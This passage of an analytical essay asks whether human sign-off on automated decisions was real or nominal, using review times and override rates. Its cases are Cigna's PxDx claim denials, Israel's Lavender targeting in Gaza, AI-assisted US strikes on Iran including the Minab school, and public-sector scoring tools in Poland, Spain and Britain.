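Four minutes is 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Cigna, since a prior authorisation can concern complex surgery, while a vitamin D test should need less thought. As a rough estimate, having doctors decide 300,000 PxDx claims in the ordinary way, at four minutes each, would take 20,000 hours, or the full working time of about 62 doctors for two months. Cigna shared the dashboard with a little over 70 doctors. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors, and on these figures he was right.

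### Does Cigna's defence justify the signature?

Cigna has defended PxDx publicly since 2023. It told Healthcare Dive that the system covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and does not use artificial intelligence. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports that, according to the company, a doctor gives each unmatched claim an "individual review", with no more than 50 arriving at a time. Cigna's fact page says that the review happens after treatment, so it denies nobody care, and that a doctor's office can appeal a refused claim or resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement that most patients pay nothing extra when Cigna refuses a claim, and that the federal agency that runs Medicare has used similar processes for years.

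Some of this is persuasive. When a review costs as much as the test, reviewing every claim makes little sense, and patients benefit if their doctors get paid faster. Refusing to pay for a blood test that has already been done is also less serious than refusing to approve surgery.

The claim that PxDx exists to speed up payment doesn't seem to fit every test on its list. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage. According to a company presentation that ProPublica obtained, Cigna was already paying for this test "for all conditions without review", so adding it could hardly have sped up payment. Cigna added the test after estimating that doing so would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. PxDx may well have sped up payment for tests that staff used to check by hand.

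The comparison with Medicare is also incomplete. ProPublica notes that Medicare and Medicaid automatically stop payment on wrongly coded claims, but do not reject claims on medical grounds that way. A doctor's office can respond to a coding refusal by checking the code, but van Terheyden's claim was refused because the test was "not medically necessary", which is a judgement about the patient.

Cigna's arguments about low cost, fast payment and the right to resubmit support, at most, an automatic rule. They don't explain why a medical director needs to sign. An insurer could publish its list, refuse any claim that doesn't match, explain that software made the decision and invite the doctor's office to send a different code or the patient's records. People could argue about whether the list was fair, but nobody would think that a doctor had considered their case. A medical director's signature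 adds nothing unless some patients are exceptions to the rule and she finds out who they are.

Cigna probably required a doctor's signature because state rules and its own insurance plans call for a doctor's decision. A former executive who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that staff thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers approved it.

Patients and their doctors can contest a wrong refusal, but Cigna expected few to do so. One company document estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. On 300,000 refusals, that is 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 refusals would stand unless a doctor's office resubmitted the claim. Ron Howrigon, another former Cigna executive, said the company knew that many patients would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than go through an appeal.

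### The lawsuit and the regulators

Two Cigna members sued in federal court in California in July 2023, and the case later grew to six plaintiffs. The main ruling so far is the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. At that stage, Judge Dale Drozd mostly had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and decide whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

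The plaintiffs said their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna answered that medical directors did make those decisions, using PxDx. Drozd held that a plan with that wording does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law separately allows only a licensed doctor or other competent health professional to deny requests on those grounds. Drozd wrote that doctors who averaged 1.2 seconds per request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm. The First Circuit had declined to draw a similar inference from the immigration board's numbers, but it was judging a finished case with the file, while Drozd was deciding only whether this case could continue.

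Drozd also ruled partly for Cigna. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified specific plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer had testified that every PxDx denial comes with a distinctive letter and that these three had none, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to contradict her. Half the plaintiffs had been wrong about whether PxDx decided their claims, which suggests that patients can tell little about how insurers review their claims.

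In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that it was an "algorithm". PxDx looks up pairs of codes on a list, so it is not AI in the current sense. That matters little for judging the doctors, because a person can sign a lookup table's output just as carelessly as a language model's.

In August 2026 the court had not yet decided what the doctors looked at, or for how long, and had set the trial for 30 November 2027. Another plaintiff left the case that month, leaving two of the original six. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027.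 A second group of patients is suing Cigna over PxDx in Connecticut, and the two cases share much of their evidence.

Regulators have asked questions but apparently haven't published any findings. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that the system, as reporters described it, raised "some red flags" because, under state law, an insurer's doctors are expected to be objective and flexible in each case. A former California insurance commissioner thought it warranted an investigation. A House committee and the Department of Labor opened inquiries. In April 2024, Rucker and Armstrong reported that the committee's chair was still monitoring the matter after Cigna shared some details, and that the department was still examining such practices.

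### Reading time as a floor

The average review time limits how many cases reviewers can have checked properly. If a proper check takes at least t seconds and reviewers average m seconds per case, they can have properly checked at most a share m/t of the cases, because checking more would have taken longer than the total review time. This is Markov's inequality.

The table applies it to Cigna for three kinds of check. Ten seconds is a guess at how long it might take to compare a pair of codes with a policy, and one minute is a guess at how long it might take to skim a one-page summary. Four minutes is the handle time for a prior authorisation.

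| Shortest time for the check | Largest share of claims that can have had it, at an average of 1.2 seconds | Largest share for the doctor with 121,000 refusals, at 9.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 12% | 95% |
| 1 minute | 2% | 16% |
| 4 minutes | 0.5% | 4% |

If a doctor needs four minutes with a patient's file, the reported average of 1.2 seconds per refusal allows at most 1,500 proper reviews among 300,000 refusals. Even if we ignore that average and assume that the busiest doctor did nothing else for two months, at least 96% of that doctor's refusals had no proper review. The check in Cigna's account is much shorter. The busiest doctor could just about have spent ten seconds comparing codes for each refusal, but only if the 1.2-second average is badly wrong.

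Short review times are weaker evidence against Cigna when claims are reviewed in batches. If 50 claims in a row are for the same test with the same unlisted diagnosis, a doctor who knows the policy can check all 50 pairs of codes at a glance, so each claim takes almost no time. She is then approving a rule once and applying it 50 times. Batching doesn't save this time when the decision depends on the medical record, because she has to read each patient's record separately.

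The calculation also cannot show that the missing check would have changed anything. If every flagged test had been unnecessary, doctors who read every file would have refused the same 300,000 claims. Van Terheyden's case shows that at least one refusal was wrong, but someone would have to read the files to find out how many others were. Cigna could draw 400 of the refusals at random and give them to a doctor who had not signed them. At four minutes each, the work would take less than four days, and it would estimate the share of wrong refusals to within about five percentage points.

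## Approval of military targets in Gaza and Iran

Reporters saw some of Cigna's internal records, but armies keep their approval logs secret, so outsiders cannot see who approved a target, what the screen showed or how many recommendations officers rejected. The evidence about Israel's bombing of Gaza after October 2023 and the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 consists of insiders' accounts to journalists, the pace of the strikes, the official rules and what the bombs hit.

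### What the officers said about Lavender

The most detailed account of Israeli practice is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call. It is based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza and had used AI to generate targets.

By their account, the Lavender program analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. It learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looks for the same ones in everyone else. Anyone who scores above a threshold becomes a potential target. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants.

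In earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to cross-check the evidence against each one. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank, which was far too many people to check under the old procedure. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

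A senior officer whom the article calls B. said the remaining check was to confirm that the target was a man, which he could tell from a voice. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human" beyond stamping the result. A strike still required an estimate of how many civilians it would kill, and officers used tracking software to learn when the target was at home.

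B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Listening for a male voice cannot catch that mistake, so officers would have approved every man on the list whether or not he was a militant, and their approval of these men was nominal. If B. is right, the content of the check matters more than its length. Officers took twenty seconds, much longer than the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna, but spending longer on the same check would have caught no more of these errors.

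At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews would take about 206 hours. One officer working eight hours a day could finish in 26 days, and ten officers in less than three. This assumes that somebody reviewed every person on the list exactly once and took as long as B. did, and neither assumption is safe. B. said that 37,000 was the peak, and that the number kept changing as the army moved the threshold. Being on the list also did not mean that a person would be bombed. One officer described moving straight on when a strike fell through, because "you have another 36,000 waiting". The 206 hours is therefore the time needed to check the whole list once, and nobody has shown that officers worked those hours.

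If "dozens" means 50 men a day, B.'s daily checks took about 17 minutes in total. Spending five minutes on each man would have taken him a little over four hours. His other duties may have left no time for that, but he gave a different reason. He said officers did more checking at first and stopped doing so because the machine was right most of the time.

### Where the 10% error rate came from

The officers said that before the army approved the lists, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged that 90% had links to Hamas. The widely repeated 10% error rate comes from this check. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 errors.

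With 300 people in the sample, the margin of error is about three and a half percentage points, so the true number of mistakes on such a list would probably lie between 2,500 and 5,000. But this estimate applies only to the list the staff sampled. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, and that when it defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to bring up police officers and civil defence workers. The error rate among those people was presumably higher than 10%.

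It also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Checkers who used an equally loose definition of a militant would have counted some of Lavender's mistakes as correct. The article does not explain what evidence they used, or whether they saw Lavender's rating before making their own judgments.

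The army had tested the program and then used the result as a reason to stop reviewing individual cases. Some officers defended this. One said a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". His argument is serious, and it fits Green's evidence that human discretion often makes an algorithm's decisions worse. But the officers knew the most common cause of error and could have checked for it by finding out who was carrying the phone. A known error rate is also easier to defend when mistakes can be corrected, as they can when a railway company wrongly refuses a claim.

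### The Israeli military's answer

The military rejects much of this. Its reply, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It says analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own directives. The military also told +972 Magazine that its tools only assist officers, and it denied that a kill list existed.

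Most of the military's reply describes what the directives require. The officers describe what they did during a few weeks when, they say, the army had relaxed those requirements. Both accounts could be accurate. Elliott, a researcher on war crimes, suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the military is describing how it designed the tools, while the officers are describing how they used them under pressure. He notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure.

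The officers' and the military's accounts of what the software does are harder to reconcile. The military said that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides from a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. He described a system that learns from known militants and ranks other people by their resemblance to them, and he said the army had used it in 2021. His description supports the officers' account. He also insisted that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions", which agrees with the military's account but does not show how closely those people examined the system's recommendations.

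Elliott also tried to infer the quality of review from the pace of the bombing. The Israeli Air Force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. An Israeli academic estimated that at most 50 military lawyers were available in rotation. Elliott guessed from this that about ten would have been assessing targets at any time, and he found it implausible that so few could have reviewed the targets diligently.

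His figures are less damning than he suggests. Ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour have almost 17 minutes for each one, 50 times as long as B. spent. Those 100 hours also ended more than a week before the officers say the army approved Lavender's lists. The calculation may be evidence about legal advice in the first days of the war, but it cannot confirm B.'s account.

Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments below the article that lawyers do not have to review every target and often cannot in a large war. He added that in thousands of reviews he had often raised concerns, and had several times prevented a mistake that would have killed civilians. Those cases justified the reviews, but so few among thousands would hardly change an approval rate. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza at that point, so few of the 3,600 targets could have been too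 urgent to review carefully.

Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, two Israeli academics whom Elliott cites, describe a later stage at which lawyers and more senior intelligence officers review the software's recommendations. Mimran says these reviewers sometimes send targets back. If so, they overrode some recommendations, but he gives no figures, and the officers' account suggests that for junior militants this review mainly concerned how many civilians a strike would kill.

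### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck Iran at a similar pace. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. After the first day, that averages about 410 a day, in line with reports of 300 to 500 a day.

The campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that combines surveillance, intelligence and other data and helps staff find and manage targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Central Command says that humans make the final decisions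 about what to strike, and that AI tools turn some processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

That statement can be true whether or not the approvals are careful. If software prepares a target in seconds and the person approving it needs ten minutes, recommendations will pile up until the command adds reviewers, slows down or accepts shorter reviews. Former officials told O'Connor that the people behind the systems may be unable to keep up. We can't tell whether they could without knowing how many there were.

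The table shows the average time available per target for different numbers of reviewers on duty around the clock. It assumes that one person reviews each target and that reviews happen during the same period as the strikes.

| Reviewers on duty | Gaza, first 100 hours (36 an hour) | Iran, first day (1,000) | Iran, later weeks (about 400 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
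| 10 | 17 minutes | 14 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 100 | 2.8 hours | 2.4 hours | 6 hours |

A pace of approvals that would make review a formality for one officer would leave plenty of time if a hundred officers shared the work. The public figures don't show how many did. A Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), but that includes everyone who uses the platform, and few of them can have been approving targets in Iran.

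Officers may also have reviewed the targets long before the strikes. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer, told Reuters that Central Command would have had a longstanding list of potential targets in Iran. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, officials had been developing targets there for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. If officers had already examined 800 of the first day's 1,000 targets, ten reviewers would have had 72 minutes for each of the remaining 200.

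For this reason the later weeks may be more informative than the first day. A command presumably strikes much of its prepared list early, so more of the later targets would be new and need a fresh review. At 400 targets a day, though, even ten reviewers on duty around the clock would have had 36 minutes for each.

A careful reviewer could probably have corrected some of Maven's errors. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The figures are old, and recognising a vehicle in an image is a different task from deciding whether to bomb a building. Still, Green's objection to having staff correct a better predictor may not apply here, since the analysts were more accurate than Maven.

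Preparing targets in advance can also mean that an officer's review, though thorough and correct at the time, is out of date when somebody uses it. Reports about the worst known mistake of the campaign point to this problem.

### The Minab school

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead, most of them children, range from 157 in a United Nations report to 182 in Iranian state media. The school stood next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it.

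Investigators have established more about who fired the missile than about why. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces had carried out the attack, two officials told The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). The military then opened a formal investigation, which was to include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). Its findings reached Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. An official blamed the further delay on failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. By July, the government had not published the findings or directly accepted blame (Associated Press, 2026).

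In September a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at the school, and another at a sports centre in Lamerd. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), written for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, reports that the mission found the school to be the intended target and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had hit it by accident. But the crime the mission named was an indiscriminate attack, and Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission thought US forces had acted recklessly. These findings are consistent if the forces aimed at the building without properly establishing what it was.

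The leading explanation for the bombing of the Iranian girls' school, given to Reuters by two sources, is that the intelligence was outdated. Reuters's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that the school had been online for years, so a search for what now stood at the target location would probably have revealed the mistake.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the Minab school.

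If they are right, people went ahead despite a software warning that the information might be wrong, which is almost the opposite of automation bias. Their approval would still have been nominal as a check on this kind of error, and an organisation that looked only for excessive trust in AI would miss the problem.

It remains unclear whether AI selected the school. The New York Times reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, and Central Command declined to discuss AI's role while the investigation continued. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described the question as unresolved and said that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, was giving his opinion, and even if a human did make the final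 decision, that approval could have been nominal.

The same mistake is possible without AI. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after an intelligence failure. According to TRT World, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". The Pentagon had also reduced its capacity for this sort of work before the war with Iran. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the administration ended a programme, begun in 2022, to limit civilian harm. The programme was meant to keep track of civilians near targets and called for mapping their locations in real time, but nobody has shown that it would have saved the school.

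Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software may be good at detecting that a barracks has become a school. But if CNN's sources are right, users already had warnings in the Minab case, and more warnings will help only if someone has to resolve each one before a strike can proceed.

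### Ranking the evidence

The weight given to each kind of evidence should depend on how much more likely it would be if approval were nominal than if it were careful. By that standard, testimony is the strongest evidence, followed by outcomes, pace, and official rules.

Testimony is the only public evidence of what the reviewers checked. B.'s account reflects badly on him, which makes it less likely that he invented it, but outsiders cannot question him. The 20-second figure comes from B., although +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* later attributed it to "intelligence officers" in general. +972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's coverage does not independently confirm them. A separate Washington Post investigation, carried by the NZ Herald, drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen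 people. It supports the claim that automation made it easier to produce large numbers of targets, including low-level militants.

The officers also differ on timing. One, called E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others said that the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. This makes it hard to say how many strikes followed the 20-second check, but it doesn't undermine their description of the check.

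**Outcomes** can prove that a wrong recommendation got through, as one did at Minab. Total deaths are much harder to interpret. The officers said that the Israeli army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Under that rule, thousands of civilians would have died even if Lavender had never marked the wrong man, so we cannot infer from the death toll how often it did. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars of early American experiments with military AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose after AI arrived and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This counts against the claim that such tools make war more precise, but it does not show what part human review played.

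The pace of approvals would be stronger evidence that human approval was nominal if we knew how many reviewers there were and when they worked. Without that information, each review could have been anything from a glance to several hours of work.

Official rules are the weakest evidence about practice, because an army could publish the same directive whether its officers examined every file or checked only for a male voice. Rules still matter for assigning blame, since an officer who ignores a rule is not to blame in the same way as one whose superiors have suspended it.

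The evidence that approval became nominal is stronger for Gaza than for Iran. For some weeks, Israeli officers more likely than not approved junior male targets without any check that could have revealed a mistaken identity. There is no comparable testimony about what reviewers did in the Iran campaign as a whole, and the reports of ignored alerts concern old intelligence specifically.

As RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out, nobody can fully judge the claims about Gaza unless the military opens its systems. But it would help a great deal to know how many of Lavender's recommendations analysts rejected. If about 10% of the people on its list did not belong there, analysts who examined each person independently, as the military says they must, should have rejected about one in ten. Analysts who only listened for a man's voice would have rejected almost no men.

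## Rare overrides in public agencies and what they show

Outsiders can also try to compare how often staff reject automated recommendations with how often the recommendations are wrong at civilian agencies, which are usually less secretive than armies. They can find a rough override rate for a few agencies, but almost never an error rate, and the override rate is hard to interpret without the error rate.

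### What an override rate can prove

For the two railway clerks, the override rate combined three numbers: the error rate e, the catch rate c and the share f of right recommendations that reviewers reject. With r for the override rate, the formula was

r = e × c + (1 − e) × f

The second term cannot be negative, so e × c is never larger than r. Therefore

c ≤ r / e

Reviewers reach this limit only if they never override a right recommendation.

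An agency whose staff override 1% of 1,000 recommendations makes ten overrides. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, those overrides can stop at most ten of the 100 errors, so at least 90 take effect, however long the staff spent reading. If only 0.5% are wrong, there are five errors. The staff may have stopped all five and also overridden five correct recommendations, or they may have stopped none and overridden ten correct ones. In this second case, the 1% override rate is not evidence for or against the staff.

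The same limit applies to how much more likely staff are to approve a right recommendation than a wrong one. This gap, c − f, measures how far approval is from nominal, and it cannot exceed r / e. In the agency with 100 errors, the gap is at most ten percentage points, and it might be zero if the staff picked their ten overrides at random.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Highest possible catch rate if reviewers override 0.6% | If they override 1% | If they override 5% |
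|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 1% | 60% | no limit | no limit |
| 5% | 12% | 20% | no limit |
| 10% | 6% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 3% | 5% | 25% |

The formula is useful even when nobody knows the software's error rate. If an agency says its reviewers catch at least half of the errors, its claim implies that the error rate is at most twice the override rate. People can then debate whether the software is likely to be that accurate.

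### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes a program that Poland's labour offices began using in 2014 to sort unemployed people by their "employment potential". A clerk asked each person a series of questions and entered the answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. The program turned the answers into a score and assigned each person one of three profiles. According to an article by Niklas for the Berlin research institute HIIG, 2% of the unemployed were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

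The profile determined which forms of help the office could offer. Under the law that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal later examined, the office had to set the profile immediately after a person registered. About a third of the unemployed received Profile III, which excluded them from most programmes, and nobody had a right to appeal.

Clerks are usually reported to have changed about 0.6% of profiles, but this figure is hard to trace to a primary source, so any conclusions drawn from it are provisional. At that rate, clerks would change six profiles among 1,000 unemployed people, about 330 of whom would be in profile III. Even if all six changes moved someone out of profile III, clerks would have helped fewer than 2% of the people the program had put there.

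Whether the clerks should have changed more of the program's results depends on how often it was wrong, and there is no good public estimate of that. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, a study of the Polish algorithm, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out that such tools are hard to assess because access to them is restricted. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an agency applied its statistical model correctly or used reliable data.

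If the 0.6% figure is even roughly right, Polish clerks almost certainly let most of the program's mistakes through. They could have caught at least half of them only if the program put no more than 1.2% of people in the wrong profile. That would be a remarkably low error rate for a questionnaire about someone's chances of finding work, a subject on which two experienced advisers could easily disagree. At a more believable error rate of 10%, the clerks caught at most 6% of the errors.

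The clerks' rare overrides don't show that they were careless, because Niklas writes that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. Staff at the labour offices complained that the fixed list of help for each profile kept them from doing their jobs properly, which suggests that some of them noticed when a profile didn't fit. Approval is nominal whether a clerk sees a mistake but can't correct it or never looks for one, and training clerks to pay more attention would help only in the second case. Targets that limit how often staff depart from the software's recommendations can have the same effect as a restrictive rule.

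Without appeals, there was also one less way to find out how often the program was wrong. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, studied the system using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people, and recommended letting people appeal their category. A second official's decisions on those appeals would have given some indication of the error rate, though only among people who chose to complain.

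### Spain's risk scores for domestic violence

Spanish police use a program called VioGén, introduced in 2007, to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Officers ask the woman a series of questions and enter her answers, and the program rates her risk from none to extreme. The police then choose her protection based on that rating. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that officers discreetly check on the woman occasionally at the lowest levels and give her an alarm button at the highest.

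Officers may raise the automatic score by hand, but a 2014 study cited by AlgorithmWatch found that they kept it in 95% of cases. Eticas, which audits algorithms, gives the same figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, the summary of an outside audit. It concluded that the police were in effect leaving the decision to the program.

The 95% figure alone does not establish that. An override rate of 5% is about eight times the Polish figure, and the table shows how much difference that makes. If 5% of the scores are wrong, officers could in principle have corrected all of them, but if 20% are wrong, they corrected at most a quarter.

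These limits need one adjustment, because the AI Incident Database's entry on the audit describes the 5% as cases in which officers increased the risk level. Raising a score can correct only an underestimate, so the error rate in the formula should be the share of scores that are too low. If 10% of scores are too low and another 10% are too high, officers may have corrected up to half of the underestimates but none of the overestimates. An underestimate is more dangerous for the woman concerned, so a rule that only allows increases is defensible. But the police have a limited number of officers, and protecting someone with an inflated score leaves them less time to protect others.

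#### When is a risk score wrong?

Spain has not published the information needed to estimate how many scores are too low. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the government has not released comprehensive data on how well the system works and has refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm. Eticas says it had offered the ministry a free, confidential audit several times since 2018. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who runs Eticas, told ABC News that the engineers never had data on what happened to women after the program scored them.

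ABC News also reports that Eticas counted 71 women who were killed by current or former partners between 2003 and 2021 after receiving a score of medium, low or negligible. That period starts four years before VioGén did, so either the dates or the description of the count is wrong. Even a corrected count would not give an error rate, because it would leave out women who survived an attack and we would still need the total number of women who received such scores.

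A more basic difficulty is that a low risk score can be correct even if the woman is later attacked, whereas a railway claim is either valid or not. Suppose 10,000 women each face a 1% risk of a serious attack, and the program correctly rates them all as low risk. About 100 of them will be attacked anyway. An officer who approved those 100 scores made no mistake that better review could have prevented. High scores are also hard to check. If a woman has an alarm button and police protection and nobody attacks her, the score may have been too high, or the protection may have worked.

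A better test would be to have experienced officers reassess a random sample of cases from the full file without seeing the program's score. The share of cases in which they chose a higher level than the program's would be a usable estimate of how many scores are too low. The experienced officers could also be wrong, but their judgment is close to the right standard for the original officers, since nobody expects them to foresee what experts with the full file could not.

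#### Fewer overrides on busy days

The most informative finding about VioGén is that officers raise risk scores less often when they feel overworked, according to the AI Incident Database. We can interpret this without knowing the program's error rate, because the program has no obvious reason to become more accurate when a police station is busy. If the error rate stays the same, officers on busy days must be missing underestimates they would otherwise have corrected, making fewer unnecessary increases, or both. In each case, whether a woman's score goes up depends partly on how busy the officer is.

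This evidence is only suggestive. It concerns how officers feel, the sample does not represent all victims and lawyers, according to the audit, and busy periods might bring in different kinds of cases. The police could test it by comparing override rates with the number of reports each station received.

The audit also warns that unless officers have clear instructions about when to intervene, women may receive different scores depending on who files their case. Raising more scores would not prevent that, because the extra increases could go to women who happened to meet a more cautious officer. The override rate would then rise without changing the gap between c and f.

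The women are poorly placed to correct mistakes themselves. Only 35% of those Eticas surveyed knew their risk score, and victims who spoke to The New York Times rarely knew what part the algorithm had played in their cases. Spain in English's *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025) reports that the government has since overhauled the programme following scrutiny of its effectiveness. The 95% figure from 2014 therefore describes how officers used an older version and may no longer hold.

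### The Home Office's own records

No override rate has been published for the third system, although the agency could calculate one quickly. The British Home Office, which runs immigration enforcement, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). IPIC applies written rules to immigration records and recommends people for particular actions. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation.

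The campaign group Privacy International spent a year getting documents about IPIC through freedom of information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* argues that the tool's design pushes officials towards accepting recommendations, because they must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping the recommendations.

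The Home Office's *IPIC Reference Manual* (2025), which the group obtained, largely supports the group's description. A caseworker accepts a recommendation by clicking "Accept" and then "Submit". To reject one, she clicks "Reject", ticks at least one reason, writes an explanation and clicks "Confirm". Accepted cases remain on their tab for five days and rejected ones for 20.

But accepting takes more than two clicks if the caseworker follows the manual. Before deciding, she must look the person up in the department's main case systems, and by clicking "Submit" she confirms that she has updated them. Rejecting can also require updates there, so it takes more work than accepting, but only the few minutes needed to type an explanation. The department uses these explanations to find faults in the rules and the data. It would learn more if it also asked for a short reason with some acceptances,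 because mistakes do damage when caseworkers accept them.

#### What the Home Office says

The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records the Home Office's position that it has no targets for acceptances or rejections, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that nothing happens to a person until someone also enters the action in the main case system. The Information Commissioner accepted this, citing the user guides. User guides are official rules and, like the Israeli military's directives, are weak evidence of what people do. The Commissioner was also ruling on whether the department could keep parts of the documents secret, which did not require him to watch anyone use the tool.

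The two sides disagree about what IPIC recommends. Privacy International found references in the training materials to deportations, bail conditions and the scheme for EU citizens living in Britain. The Home Office replied that IPIC only suggests which case a caseworker should take up next, and never whether to grant an application or bail. The Commissioner sided with the department. Both descriptions could be accurate if IPIC selects people on bail for a caseworker to review but does not recommend an outcome. A wrong recommendation would then lead to an unnecessary review for some people and, more seriously, the start of enforcement action against others.

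#### What the log would reveal

A manager can download a spreadsheet from IPIC that lists each recommendation, whether staff accepted it, rejected it or put it on hold, who decided and when. The Home Office could use this to calculate the override rate for each caseworker and each rule. If the spreadsheet includes the time of day, the Home Office could also see how quickly one decision followed another.

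The spreadsheet also shows when somebody changed a decision later. A case that went from accepted to rejected is probably an error that the first review missed. Counting these cases would give the department a minimum number of missed errors with little effort.

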